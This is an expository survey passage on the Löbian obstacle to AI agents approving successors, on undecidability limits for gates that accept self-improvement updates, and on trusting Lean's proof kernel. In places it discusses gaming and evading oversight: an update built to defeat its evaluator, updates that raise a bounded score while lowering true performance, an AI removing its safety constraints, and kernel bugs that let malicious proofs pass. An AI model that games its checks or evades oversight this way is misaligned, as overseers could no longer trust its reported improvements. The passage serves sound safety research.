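Short proofs of bounded consistency are much more likely to affect a real decision than extreme speed-ups like the one for TREE(3). They are relevant whenever an agent relies on proofs from axioms that it cannot prove consistent, which includes every agent that uses PA or ZFC. Extreme speed-ups require an unusual statement, and the known examples concern processes that outlast any practical deadline. A more modest speed-up could still matter, for instance if a safety property has a proof of a million symbols in one system but needs a trillion in another. Pudlák's conjecture suggests that this is most likely when an agent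 has to assess a system that reasons from stronger axioms than its own.

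## An agent that must approve a successor using the same axioms

An agent can have trouble assessing another system even when both reason from the same axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They asked whether an agent that acts only when it can prove the action is safe could approve a successor that follows the same rule. A successor is a program that the agent builds or becomes, and that acts after it. A design "tiles" if each generation can approve another of the same design, like tiles that continue a pattern across a floor.

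### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an agent runs a water-treatment plant. Its axioms, T, include PA and a computer model of the plant. For any action a, let Safe(a) be the statement that, in this model, the chlorine level never exceeds a fixed limit after the agent takes action a. This is a universal statement, because a finite calculation would reveal any moment when the level was too high. The agent takes action a only if it has found a proof of Safe(a) in T.

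One available action is to hand the plant over to a faster program with the same axioms and rule. If the agent could predict everything the faster program would do, it could check each action itself, but then it would have little reason to build the program. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the trust the agent needs to planning a trip to a new city, where you choose the driving route beforehand but leave the individual steps to your future self.

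The agent therefore has to reason about the successor's actions in general:

1. The successor takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T of Safe(b).
2. If T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b) is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes is safe.

T can prove line 1 by examining the successor's code. Line 2 looks just as harmless, but T cannot prove it in general.

The same difficulty arises without any handover of control. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that builds an assistant to look for proofs. When the assistant reports that it has proved a theorem, the machine knows that T proves the theorem, but it can't conclude that the theorem is true. It has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows that the proof will pass.

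### Löb's theorem

Let □S stand for "T proves S". Line 2 then has the form □S → S, where S is Safe(b). In 1955 Martin Löb proved that T can prove □S → S only if T can prove S. He was answering a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability.

The proof uses a sentence L, constructed in much the same way as Gödel's, for which T proves this equivalence:

L is true if and only if □L → S.

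It also uses three facts, which hold for PA and for any stronger theory whose axioms an algorithm can recognise:

- If T proves P, then T also proves □P, by checking the proof.
- T proves that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q, because anyone can join the two proofs.
- T proves that □P implies □□P, because it can prove that its own way of checking proofs works.

Now suppose that T proves □S → S.

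1. T proves L → (□L → S), from the equivalence.
2. T proves □(L → (□L → S)), by checking the proof in step 1.
3. T proves □L → □(□L → S), by joining proofs.
4. T proves □L → (□□L → □S), by joining proofs again.
5. T proves □L → □□L.
6. T proves □L → □S, from steps 4 and 5.
7. T proves □L → S, from step 6 and the assumption.
8. T proves L, because L is equivalent to the statement in step 7.
9. T proves □L, by checking the proof of L.
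10. T proves S, from steps 7 and 9.

Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If S is 0 = 1, then □S → S means that T is consistent, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

The result is surprising because □S → S seems weak enough for PA to prove even when it can't prove S. But by Löb's theorem, any PA proof of "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" can be turned into a PA proof of the conjecture itself.

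### Exactly what T cannot prove

If T proved line 2 for every action b, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that every action is safe. Some actions are presumably dangerous, such as opening the chlorine valve fully and leaving it open. T can also prove that such an action is unsafe, by calculating what happens, so T would be inconsistent.

The unprovable statement is therefore □Safe(b) → Safe(b), for any action b that T cannot prove safe. It is trivially true because T has no proof that b is safe, which also means the successor will never take b. But T cannot prove that it lacks such a proof, because proving that any statement is unprovable in T would also prove T's consistency.

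This statement is itself universal, because it means that for every possible proof and every moment, either the proof is not a T-proof of Safe(b) or the chlorine level at that moment is within the limit. If T is sound, T can't refute the statement either, so the statement is independent of T.

A slightly stronger theory, T plus the axiom that T is consistent, can prove that any action T proves safe is safe. If b were dangerous, a finite calculation would show the chlorine level going over the limit, so T would refute Safe(b). Since T is consistent, it could not also prove Safe(b). The stronger theory can therefore approve the successor.

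For some goals, T's consistency is not enough. A consistent but unsound theory could prove "The tank will eventually be refilled" when it is false, because this is not a universal statement. To trust T's proofs of such statements, an agent needs an axiom about T's soundness. ZFC can establish PA's soundness because it can prove that PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers and that the rules of inference preserve truth.

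### A chain of weaker theories

This suggests a simple workaround. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that T is consistent, let T₂ be T₁ plus the axiom that T₁ is consistent, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T. The agent that uses T cannot approve a successor that also uses T.

Starting with infinitely many consistency axioms doesn't remove the limit. An agent that accepts all of T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on can approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any n, but it has to choose a particular n, and the chain ends n generations later. The same is true for theories indexed by larger ordinals, since no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

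Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. For example, an agent that uses PA and also accepts PA's halting proofs as reliable can prove Goodstein's theorem, but a successor limited to PA cannot.

In practice, these drawbacks look small. An agent that had to approve a new version of itself a thousand times a second would use up a billion theories in less than 12 days, but a designer could just as easily start with n = 10¹⁰⁰. Defining Tₙ takes little more space than writing down n, and anyone who believes that T is sound should accept all these theories. However, the chain does not provide a design that can approve an exact copy of itself, which is what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted.

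### Two constructions that don't run down

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to keep the theories from weakening. One reverses the chain. The theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on all contain PA, and each Uₙ also has the axioms "if Uₙ₊₁ proves S, then S". Each generation then accepts the proofs of the next, and none is weaker than PA.

In this simple form, the theories are inconsistent. U₀ can prove that any of its own proofs becomes a proof in U₁ if every index in it goes up by one. Since U₀ assumes that U₁'s proofs are correct, it can prove that its own are correct too, and by Löb's theorem it then proves every statement.

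To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made the special axioms of Uₙ apply only if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Any particular theory can check this for its own index, so in practice it can always use the axioms. But the argument that shifts the indices needs the condition to hold for every number, which is equivalent to ZF being consistent, and these theories cannot prove that.

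The construction has a serious drawback: U₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. This is because U₀ can still carry out the shifting argument on the assumption that ZF is consistent, and the argument ends in a contradiction. An agent that relied on U₀ could wait forever for a search through ZF's theorems to turn up a contradiction.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a related danger, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must close a valve but can do so on any day. Each day it may leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself if it can prove that the valve will eventually be closed. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either close the valve or have a proof that a later version will. If it accepts such a proof without further grounds, it concludes that the valve will be closed, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and the valve is never closed. A successful theory of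 trust has to avoid both this paradox and the inconsistency that Löb's theorem produces.

The other construction is called parametric polymorphism. It uses a single theory, K, which contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. For every statement S, K has this axiom:

If κ > 0 and K proves S, then S holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

The agent's rule now requires a proof that an action is safe for the next κ steps. When a successor has such a proof and κ is above 0, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps, so parent and successor can use the same theory.

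K is consistent because its axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold because their condition fails. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then everything K proves is true when κ is n. This makes the new axioms true when κ is n + 1, so by induction they hold for every value of κ.

The designers can see that κ might be arbitrarily large, but K cannot even prove that κ is above 0. The agent's trust in its successor therefore always depends on a condition that the agent can't prove. It also isn't clear what κ would represent for a real agent.

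Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar developed a version of this idea for the proof assistant HOL4 in their 2015 paper *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. Their system can infer S from "higher-order logic proves S", but only by assuming that a large cardinal exists. To extend this to systems that replace themselves, they assume an infinite series of large cardinals. The agent would again use stronger axioms than those whose proofs it accepts.

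### Changing the rule instead of the axioms

A designer could also change the agent's rule. Weaver considers letting the agent take an action a if T proves either Safe(a) or □Safe(a). The agent could then act on an assistant's report, or when a short argument shows that a proof exists but the proof itself is too long to write down.

The new rule still leaves gaps. T might prove "Safe(a) or □Safe(a)" without proving either part, although the action is safe in both cases. T might also prove that it can prove each of infinitely many cases without being able to prove the general claim, as PA does with Goodstein sequences. Weaver shows that this second kind of gap exists in every consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. T can prove that, for every number n, it proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If n doesn't code such a proof, a finite check shows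 this. If it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything. But T cannot prove that no n codes such a proof, because that would prove its own consistency.

A more generous rule would approve every action, including leaving the chlorine valve open. Under this rule, an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. This allows proofs about proofs to any depth, but doesn't require the chain to end in a proof of safety. For any action, T can prove from the definition that if T proves the action acceptable, then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is acceptable.

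Weaver's own solution adds a predicate, "assertible", meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for a statement. In his system, A always implies "A is assertible", but the converse is not an axiom. He also drops the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, so he doesn't assume that every statement either is or isn't assertible. Without these restrictions, a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not assertible" would lead to a contradiction.

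The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver also shows that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves that one is assertible. An agent could therefore act on "it is assertible that a is safe" and rely on an assistant's theorems without repeating the proofs. But it cannot infer "a is safe" from "it is assertible that a is safe". Weaver's consistency proof gives the designers a reason to think assertible safety is enough, and they have to build that judgement into the rule.

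A cruder rule could allow an action if T proves it safe, or if it consists only of starting a program with exactly the same rule. Comparing the code is enough to verify the second condition in T. If T is sound, every other action that any generation takes will be safe. No agent in the chain proves this, so the designers have to rely on their own confidence in T, and no generation can adopt better axioms or a better rule. That may be acceptable to a designer who wants a faster copy of a system that already works.

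### Limits on the length of proofs

A real successor has limited memory, so it can only use proofs up to some length n. T can prove "if Safe(b) has a proof of at most n symbols, then b is safe", and Pudlák's method for ruling out short contradictions keeps the length of T's proof polynomial in n. So an agent that reasons in T can approve a successor that uses exactly the same axioms, if the successor's proofs have a fixed maximum length.

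Because of the lower bounds on such proofs, the approval still has to get longer as n grows. If it takes more than n symbols, the parent needs a higher limit than its successor. Limits would then shrink from one generation to the next, much as the theories do in the weakening chain.

T cannot avoid this with one proof that covers all lengths. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and suppose T proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. T then proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k. The limit on proof length can be much smaller than k, as long as it grows fast enough compared with the number of digits in k.

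Critch used this theorem to get two programs to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

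Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other when the limit on proof length, k, is large enough, even though each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other's and one would expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Let p(k) be the statement that the two copies cooperate. FairBot's code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. By the bounded theorem, p(k) is true for large k.

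The same theorem that blocks the approval of a successor is useful here because a proof of cooperation causes the cooperation, whereas a proof that the chlorine level will stay low has no effect on the chlorine. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the cooperation result by machine. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states the bounded theorem for a particular extension of PA without assuming Critch's efficiency conditions.

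### Agents that don't know what they believe

One can also block Löb's argument by rejecting one of its steps. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) does this for logics of belief, in which □P means "the agent believes P". The usual logics include positive introspection, the principle that an agent who believes P also believes that it believes P. Step 5 of the proof relies on this principle. If the agent can also consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows. The usual logics also assume that the agent never believes a contradiction, and Ahrenbach shows that these principles together imply that it does believe one.

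Ahrenbach's two "Löb-safe" logics drop positive introspection. In the stronger one, an agent that believes P must consider it possible that it knows P but need not believe that it believes P. Ahrenbach thinks this fits people and other reasoners with incomplete evidence.

Ahrenbach's approach is less helpful for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent. Checking a proof is a calculation, so any theory T containing PA can prove that □P implies □□P when □ means "T proves". An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of T therefore can't drop this principle. Ahrenbach's logics could only describe an agent that forms beliefs in some other way, and he doesn't work out when such an agent should approve a successor.

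### How much the obstacle matters

Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), argues that the obstacle is largely irrelevant. AI began to succeed when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning, and he thinks that insisting on logical certainty makes an agent too inefficient to behave intelligently. He also considers the certainty an illusion, because an agent's proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities for its observations and on its memory not being corrupted. For example, a proof in T that the chlorine will stay within its limit is only as reliable as the model of the plant.

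He also argues that agents can do without infinite sets. Using a physical limit calculated by Seth Lloyd, he estimates that the universe can have at most 2^(10^124) states over the next trillion years. A theory about a fixed finite collection of objects is complete, because one can replace "for every x" with a list of all the cases. Such a theory can't express its own consistency in the usual way, since that is a claim about infinitely many possible proofs. So Gödel's second theorem and the obstacle it creates don't apply.

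This does remove the independence, because PA can settle any question with bounds on time and memory by checking a finite list of cases. But the list would be too long for anyone to write out. Hibbard accepts that an agent with limited resources may fail to find proofs of some true statements about itself and its successors. The agent would still benefit from a short argument that its successor's proofs are reliable, and the results on bounded consistency suggest that such arguments get longer as the successor's proofs get longer.

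Abram Demski has worked on tiling for years, but he too has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks results about probabilities can be strong enough without the suspicious-looking devices that the logical solutions need. He also thinks agents are better described as maximising expected value than as proving every action safe, and he would rather prove safety properties of a whole system. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to be important for cooperation.

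Demski hasn't abandoned the underlying question, though. If an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it, even if they never intend to let it modify itself. They therefore have reason to ask which properties an agent would choose to keep. An agent that works with probabilities also has to decide how far to rely on its successor's estimates. A good record is some evidence that those estimates are reliable, but a more capable successor will face decisions unlike any in the record. So some account of when trust is justified seems necessary whether or not the agent uses proofs.

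Progress on such an account has been limited. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant wrote that the existing results covered only restricted kinds of agent, such as those that seek a good enough outcome rather than the best one. A limited tiling result has since appeared for agents based on logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to unproved statements and learns to rely on its own later estimates. Demski hopes to improve on it considerably, but he thinks tiling theory is still far from giving practical advice that isn't obvious.

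Some papers treat the obstacle mainly as a limit to work within. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor and aims for approximate trust over a fixed period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) mentions the obstacle alongside limits on testing arbitrary updates, which apply to whole families of programs rather than one particular successor.

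### Whether the independence affects the decision

The obstacle is the most natural example so far of an independent statement that bears on a decision. The agent meets it just by considering whether to build something like itself, without being given a strange program, because a sound T cannot settle whether T's proofs of safety are reliable.

Yet the answer may matter less to the choice than it seems. An agent that declines to build the successor will go on acting on proofs from T. If T proves that some dangerous action is safe, the agent may find the proof and take the action itself. T's unreliability counts against building the successor only to the extent that the successor would find more proofs, run for longer or control more than the agent would. A much faster successor might do all three, so the question still matters, but the agent already runs most of the risk.

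The agent also has an unusually good candidate for a stronger axiom, namely that T is consistent. This axiom is enough when the safety claims are universal, and it is hard to see why anyone willing to act on T's proofs would reject it. If the successor's proofs have a fixed maximum length, the agent can work in T without the axiom, but it needs a longer proof.

The independence stops the agent from acting only because the agent must prove every action acceptable from one fixed set of axioms. Human engineers rely on PA even though it cannot prove its own consistency. They have other grounds for trusting it, including a clear idea of what whole numbers are and a long record without contradictions. An agent that could count such grounds as evidence would have no special difficulty approving a successor that uses the same axioms. It would still have to check whether the successor's code follows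 the rule and whether the model of the plant is accurate, and mistakes there seem far more likely than a contradiction in arithmetic.

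## Automatic approval of self-improvements

An agent that considers a single successor can read the successor's code and look for a proof about it. A system that improves itself by trial and error may produce thousands of candidate updates, and its developers may let an automatic test decide whether to accept each one. Brian Moser and colleagues proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no such test can be right about every possible update. Other recent papers derive similar limits. These limits don't imply that nobody can verify advanced AI, although some of the papers conclude that they do.

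### Rice's theorem

A semantic property of a program concerns what it does when it runs, such as whether it always stops. Code length is not a semantic property, because two programs of different lengths can behave identically. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly decide whether each program has it.

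Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program squares its input. To find out whether some program A stops on an input i, we could write a new program that runs A on i, ignores the result, and then squares its own input. The new program squares its input exactly when A stops on i, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument shows that no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into safe and dangerous, because a program that runs A on i and then does something dangerous is dangerous exactly when A stops.

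Like Turing's result on the halting problem, the theorem covers a whole family of questions and doesn't identify any independent one.

### A gate that always gives an answer

Moser and colleagues give a program a score of 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate receives the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and must always halt with "accept" or "reject". The gate is sound if every update it accepts raises the score, and complete if it accepts every update that raises the score. Their first theorem is that no gate is both sound and complete.

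Let p be a program that immediately outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let q be a program that does the following on input 0:

1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1, so the gate has missed an improvement.

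Rice's theorem already rules out a perfect gate because, for a fixed p, improving on p is a semantic property of q. The new proof also shows how to build, for any given gate, an update that defeats it. Moser and colleagues see this as a formal version of a system learning to exploit its evaluator.

However, whether q is an improvement is not independent of PA. The gate always halts, so q does too, and PA can prove q's output by listing the steps of the computation. A second gate with enough time to run the first could classify q correctly, but it would fail on a different program.

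An easier task is to find just one improvement in a list of proposals. Moser and colleagues let the search program read the code that generates the list, but the search still can't always succeed. Suppose the first proposal outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 otherwise, and every other proposal is p itself. If the search selects the first proposal, it has chosen something no better than p, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement.

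Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, and is wrong about any given update at most a third of the time. Its run on each update can go only finitely many ways. A deterministic program could simulate them all, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept the update if that probability is at least a half. That program would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an attacker to build the bad update, but doesn't make the gate correct. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person.

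### Limits on time and on the number of proposals

A perfect search becomes possible if its designers limit how long each program may run, how many proposals the search considers, and how long each proposal takes to generate. The search can then run every proposed program and find an improvement if there is one, as measured by a bounded score that counts only answers given within the time limit.

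The self-referential argument fails here because the search takes longer than any program it tests. A proposal that tried to run the search would exceed its time limit and score 0. The limits can vary, as long as the search can calculate them in advance.

A series of updates can still raise the bounded score while making the system worse. Moser and colleagues prove this with programs like the following, which attempt four tasks. The true score counts every task a program eventually gets right.

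| Version | Right within the limit | Right, but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After one update | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| After two updates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each update makes one task faster and breaks another. The gate accepts these updates because its bounded score does not count slow successes. With 1,000 tasks, 500 such updates would raise the bounded score from 0 to 500 and lower the true score from 1,000 to 500.

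Moser and colleagues recommend retesting periodically with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the system adapted to the test schedule. This problem seems much more likely in practice than an update written to contradict its gate, since it needs no adversary. It also does not involve independence, because every program in the table stops.

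### Updates that come with proofs

Another kind of gate accepts an update only if there is a proof, from fixed and sound axioms, that the update raises the score. For example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change increases its expected utility. Such a gate is always sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many improvements.

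Whether a new program q improves on the current program p can be independent of ZFC. Suppose p searches ZFC's theorems for a contradiction and outputs 1 if it finds one, while q immediately outputs 1. Then q is an improvement if and only if ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot settle if it is sound. But the agent doesn't need to know whether q is an improvement, because 1 is the highest possible score and replacing p with q can't lower it. A gate that required a proof that q is at least as good as p would accept the update. The independent question would affect the decision only if switching had some disadvantage.

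### Systems that people trust

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) studies systems that judge whether a program always stops, and that can answer "don't know". The paper calls a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it has some chance of solving each case in which a human can prove the answer. The paper shows that no such system can be all three.

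In the simplest case, the system is deterministic and always stops. A program can run the system on the program's own code, loop forever if the answer is "always stops", and stop otherwise. An accurate system can't answer "always stops", because the program would then loop forever, so the program stops. People who assume the system is accurate can prove this, but the system can't give the right answer.

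The result depends on a program being able to run the system, and on a very strict definition of "human-level", under which a single unsolved case makes the system fail. The human proof also assumes that the system is accurate. The system might be able to prove that, if it is accurate, the program stops, but it can't answer "always stops" without making that answer false. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases.

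They also prove a version with a time limit. There is a program with a short proof that it won't stop within T steps, again assuming that the system is accurate, but the system must answer "don't know" about this program unless it runs for almost T steps itself. So if programs can run their checker, a time limit is not enough to avoid the problem. The checker may also need more time than the programs it checks, as in Moser and colleagues' bounded search.

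### Systems that keep changing

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can be certified as permanently safe. The argument concerns a fixed procedure that turns each program into its next version, and it assumes that:

- the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, and not on how its code is written;
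- a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and its next version is also unsafe;
- at least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will keep the same status, safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

This theorem is correct, but the conclusion about changing systems doesn't follow from it. Suppose "safe" means stopping on every input. Each new version first runs the old version on input 0. If the result is 7, the new version loops forever. Otherwise, it answers every input with the old version's output plus 1.

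All three assumptions hold, because a program that always outputs 7 is safe but its next version isn't. Yet a program that always outputs 8 turns into one that always outputs 9, then 10, and so on. Its behaviour changes at every step, and a simple induction proves that every version is safe.

Gumbau Mezquita also says that no algorithm can predict whether the next version will be safe, even when the present one is known to be safe. But in this example, an algorithm can predict this by running the present version on input 0 and checking whether it outputs 7. The problem is undecidable only because it includes programs whose safety nobody has established.

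### From every program to one program

Other papers make a similar leap. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) starts from Gödel's and Turing's theorems and concludes that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. But undecidability means only that no single method works for every program. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to verify. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

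A designer can choose a program that is easy to verify. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, suggest building AI systems from parts that provably have the desired property, combining them in ways that preserve it, and ensuring that every run halts. They also describe a filter that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. The filter works for any model that always halts, but someone still has to define which outputs are acceptable.

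A gate can also reject updates it can't verify, much as termination checkers sometimes return "I do not know". These checkers are still useful. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko's *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* presents one that can handle more than 20,000 lines of code, and they tested it on device drivers.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, estimates how many more improvements a gate can accept if it uses proofs. A gate that classifies updates by their features must become very strict to keep its total risk small over a long series of updates. In one calculation with a million updates, the best such gate could accept only about 87 improvements, while a proof-based gate could accept about 500,000. Scrivens also tested a simple proof-based gate on GPT-2, a small language model. This gate accepts only changes too small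 to use up a known safety margin. It accepted about 35 per cent of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, although the guarantee relied on estimates of how sensitive the model was to changes.

Finally, a designer can limit running time or memory. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, points out that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. But no known method can verify even fairly simple properties of every neural network in a reasonable amount of computing time.

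Agarwal also argues that a finite number of tests can't certify a program's behaviour on infinitely many inputs. In one example, the program outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold, and tests at 0.03 and 0.07 can't show whether the threshold is 0.04 or 0.06. But a verifier that reads the code can find the threshold, so the limits of testing don't automatically apply to proofs about code.

### Whether a general system would stay verifiable

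The best reply is that a general system that modifies itself may leave the class of programs that its designers can verify. The paper that CSER criticised assumes that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as subroutines. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but argues that this doesn't cover later versions of the system. Any checker able to follow a fully general system would also have to be general, so it would be just as hard to verify.

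CSER replies that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A gate that requires a proof with every update would enforce such a restriction if the system couldn't bypass the gate. The gate wouldn't have to be as capable as the system, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. It would refuse some good updates. If new versions had to approve later ones using the same axioms, the Löbian obstacle would apply.

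The reply is more convincing as a prediction about what developers will do. Requiring proofs would slow a system's improvement, so a developer in a hurry might rely on tests instead. Nobody has a precise definition of good behaviour for a general-purpose AI, so it is also unclear what the proofs should establish. Stronger axioms would not help with either problem.

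## Trusting a proof checker that cannot prove itself consistent

A gate that demands a proof with every update is no more reliable than the program that checks the proofs. Mathematicians and AI companies already depend on such programs daily. Hardly anyone will read the 13 million lines of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and most people who accept the proof do so because Lean has checked it. If Lean's axioms were inconsistent, Lean could accept a proof of something false. ZFC cannot prove that Lean's axioms are consistent unless ZFC is itself inconsistent.

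### What Lean checks

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Lean checks a proof by working out the object's type and comparing it with the statement.

A small part of Lean called the kernel checks proofs. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that mistakes in the tools that help people find proofs are harmless, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof those tools produce.

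Besides the kernel's rules, Lean has three axioms that its users regard as standard:

- **propext:** two statements that imply each other are equal.
- **Quot.sound:** if we form a new type by grouping related objects together, related objects become equal in it. This is how the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) become the same fraction.
- **Classical.choice:** from any type that has a member, we can pick one.

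A user can have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. The list also reveals gaps in the proof, because Lean treats an unfinished step, marked "sorry", as an extra axiom.

### How strong Lean's logic is

Lean arranges its types in a series of universes, each a member of the next, so that no universe contains itself. In a 2019 thesis, Mario Carneiro interpreted the types as sets and used inaccessible cardinals to interpret the universes. An inaccessible cardinal is so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, which is why ZFC cannot prove that one exists.

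Carneiro's interpretation represents each Lean type as a set, and every object Lean can construct belongs to the set for its type. The statement "false" is represented by the empty set, so it has no proof. Each proof uses only finitely many universes. Lean is therefore consistent if, for every n, ZFC remains consistent with the added axiom that at least n inaccessible cardinals exist.

In 1997, Benjamin Werner had worked in the other direction, modeling set theory inside type theory. He represented a set as a type A together with a set for each member of A, and counted two sets as equal if every member of each equals some member of the other. With enough universes, these objects obey ZFC with any chosen number of inaccessible cardinals. A contradiction in ZFC would therefore give a contradiction in Lean.

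If ZFC proved that Lean is consistent, it would also prove its own consistency, because it can verify Werner's translation. ZFC can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. If Lean is consistent and ZFC is sound, ZFC cannot prove that Lean is inconsistent either. "Lean is consistent" is then independent of ZFC, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a Lean proof. The same holds for Rocq, whose type theory is closely related to Lean's and equally strong once we add a form of the axiom of choice.

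For many theorems, consistency is not enough, because consistent axioms can still prove false statements. Bresolin and Mamino showed in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) that Lean and ZFC with these inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, so Lean is as trustworthy as that set theory for such statements. A mathematician who believes in the cardinals and sees a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture should therefore believe the conjecture, even though it is not a universal statement.

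These results describe Lean's logic on paper, and the current version of Lean adds features that the 2019 proof did not cover. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) expects the main results to still hold with these additions. He also reports an error in one of the thesis's technical lemmas, though the consistency proof can avoid it.

### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel is correct if no input makes it accept an invalid proof. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that this is a universal statement, so no number of successful tests can establish it.

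According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. The developers then extended the kernel for Lean 4, largely to make it faster, and introduced some bugs. AI models have recently become good at finding them.

Patrick Hulin found a flaw in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July 2026, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The flaw let a malicious program running alongside the kernel make it accept a proof of any statement. But such a program could already cheat in cruder ways, and the recommended method for checking suspicious proofs was not vulnerable.

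Ramana Kumar found a more serious bug, which the developers fixed six days later. It concerned types whose members can contain collections of other members, such as a tree with a list of subtrees. If the collection had a parameter that its definition never used, the kernel failed to check what the user supplied for it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that this bug could defeat even the recommended method. Nanoda, an independently written kernel, had a different bug instead, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

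The Lean Language Reference documents more fixes after this. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists several more soundness bugs, including another that could affect the recommended method. On 21 August, the developers closed a gap in the kernel's checks on newly defined types (*Lean 4.33.1*, 2026). *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from 14 September, reports three more soundness problems found by AI adversarial testing.

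A bug outside the kernel can also mislead a user. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses a bug in a function for cutting up strings to make Lean display a nonsensical proof as checked. The security company Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. It recommends checking them with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean.

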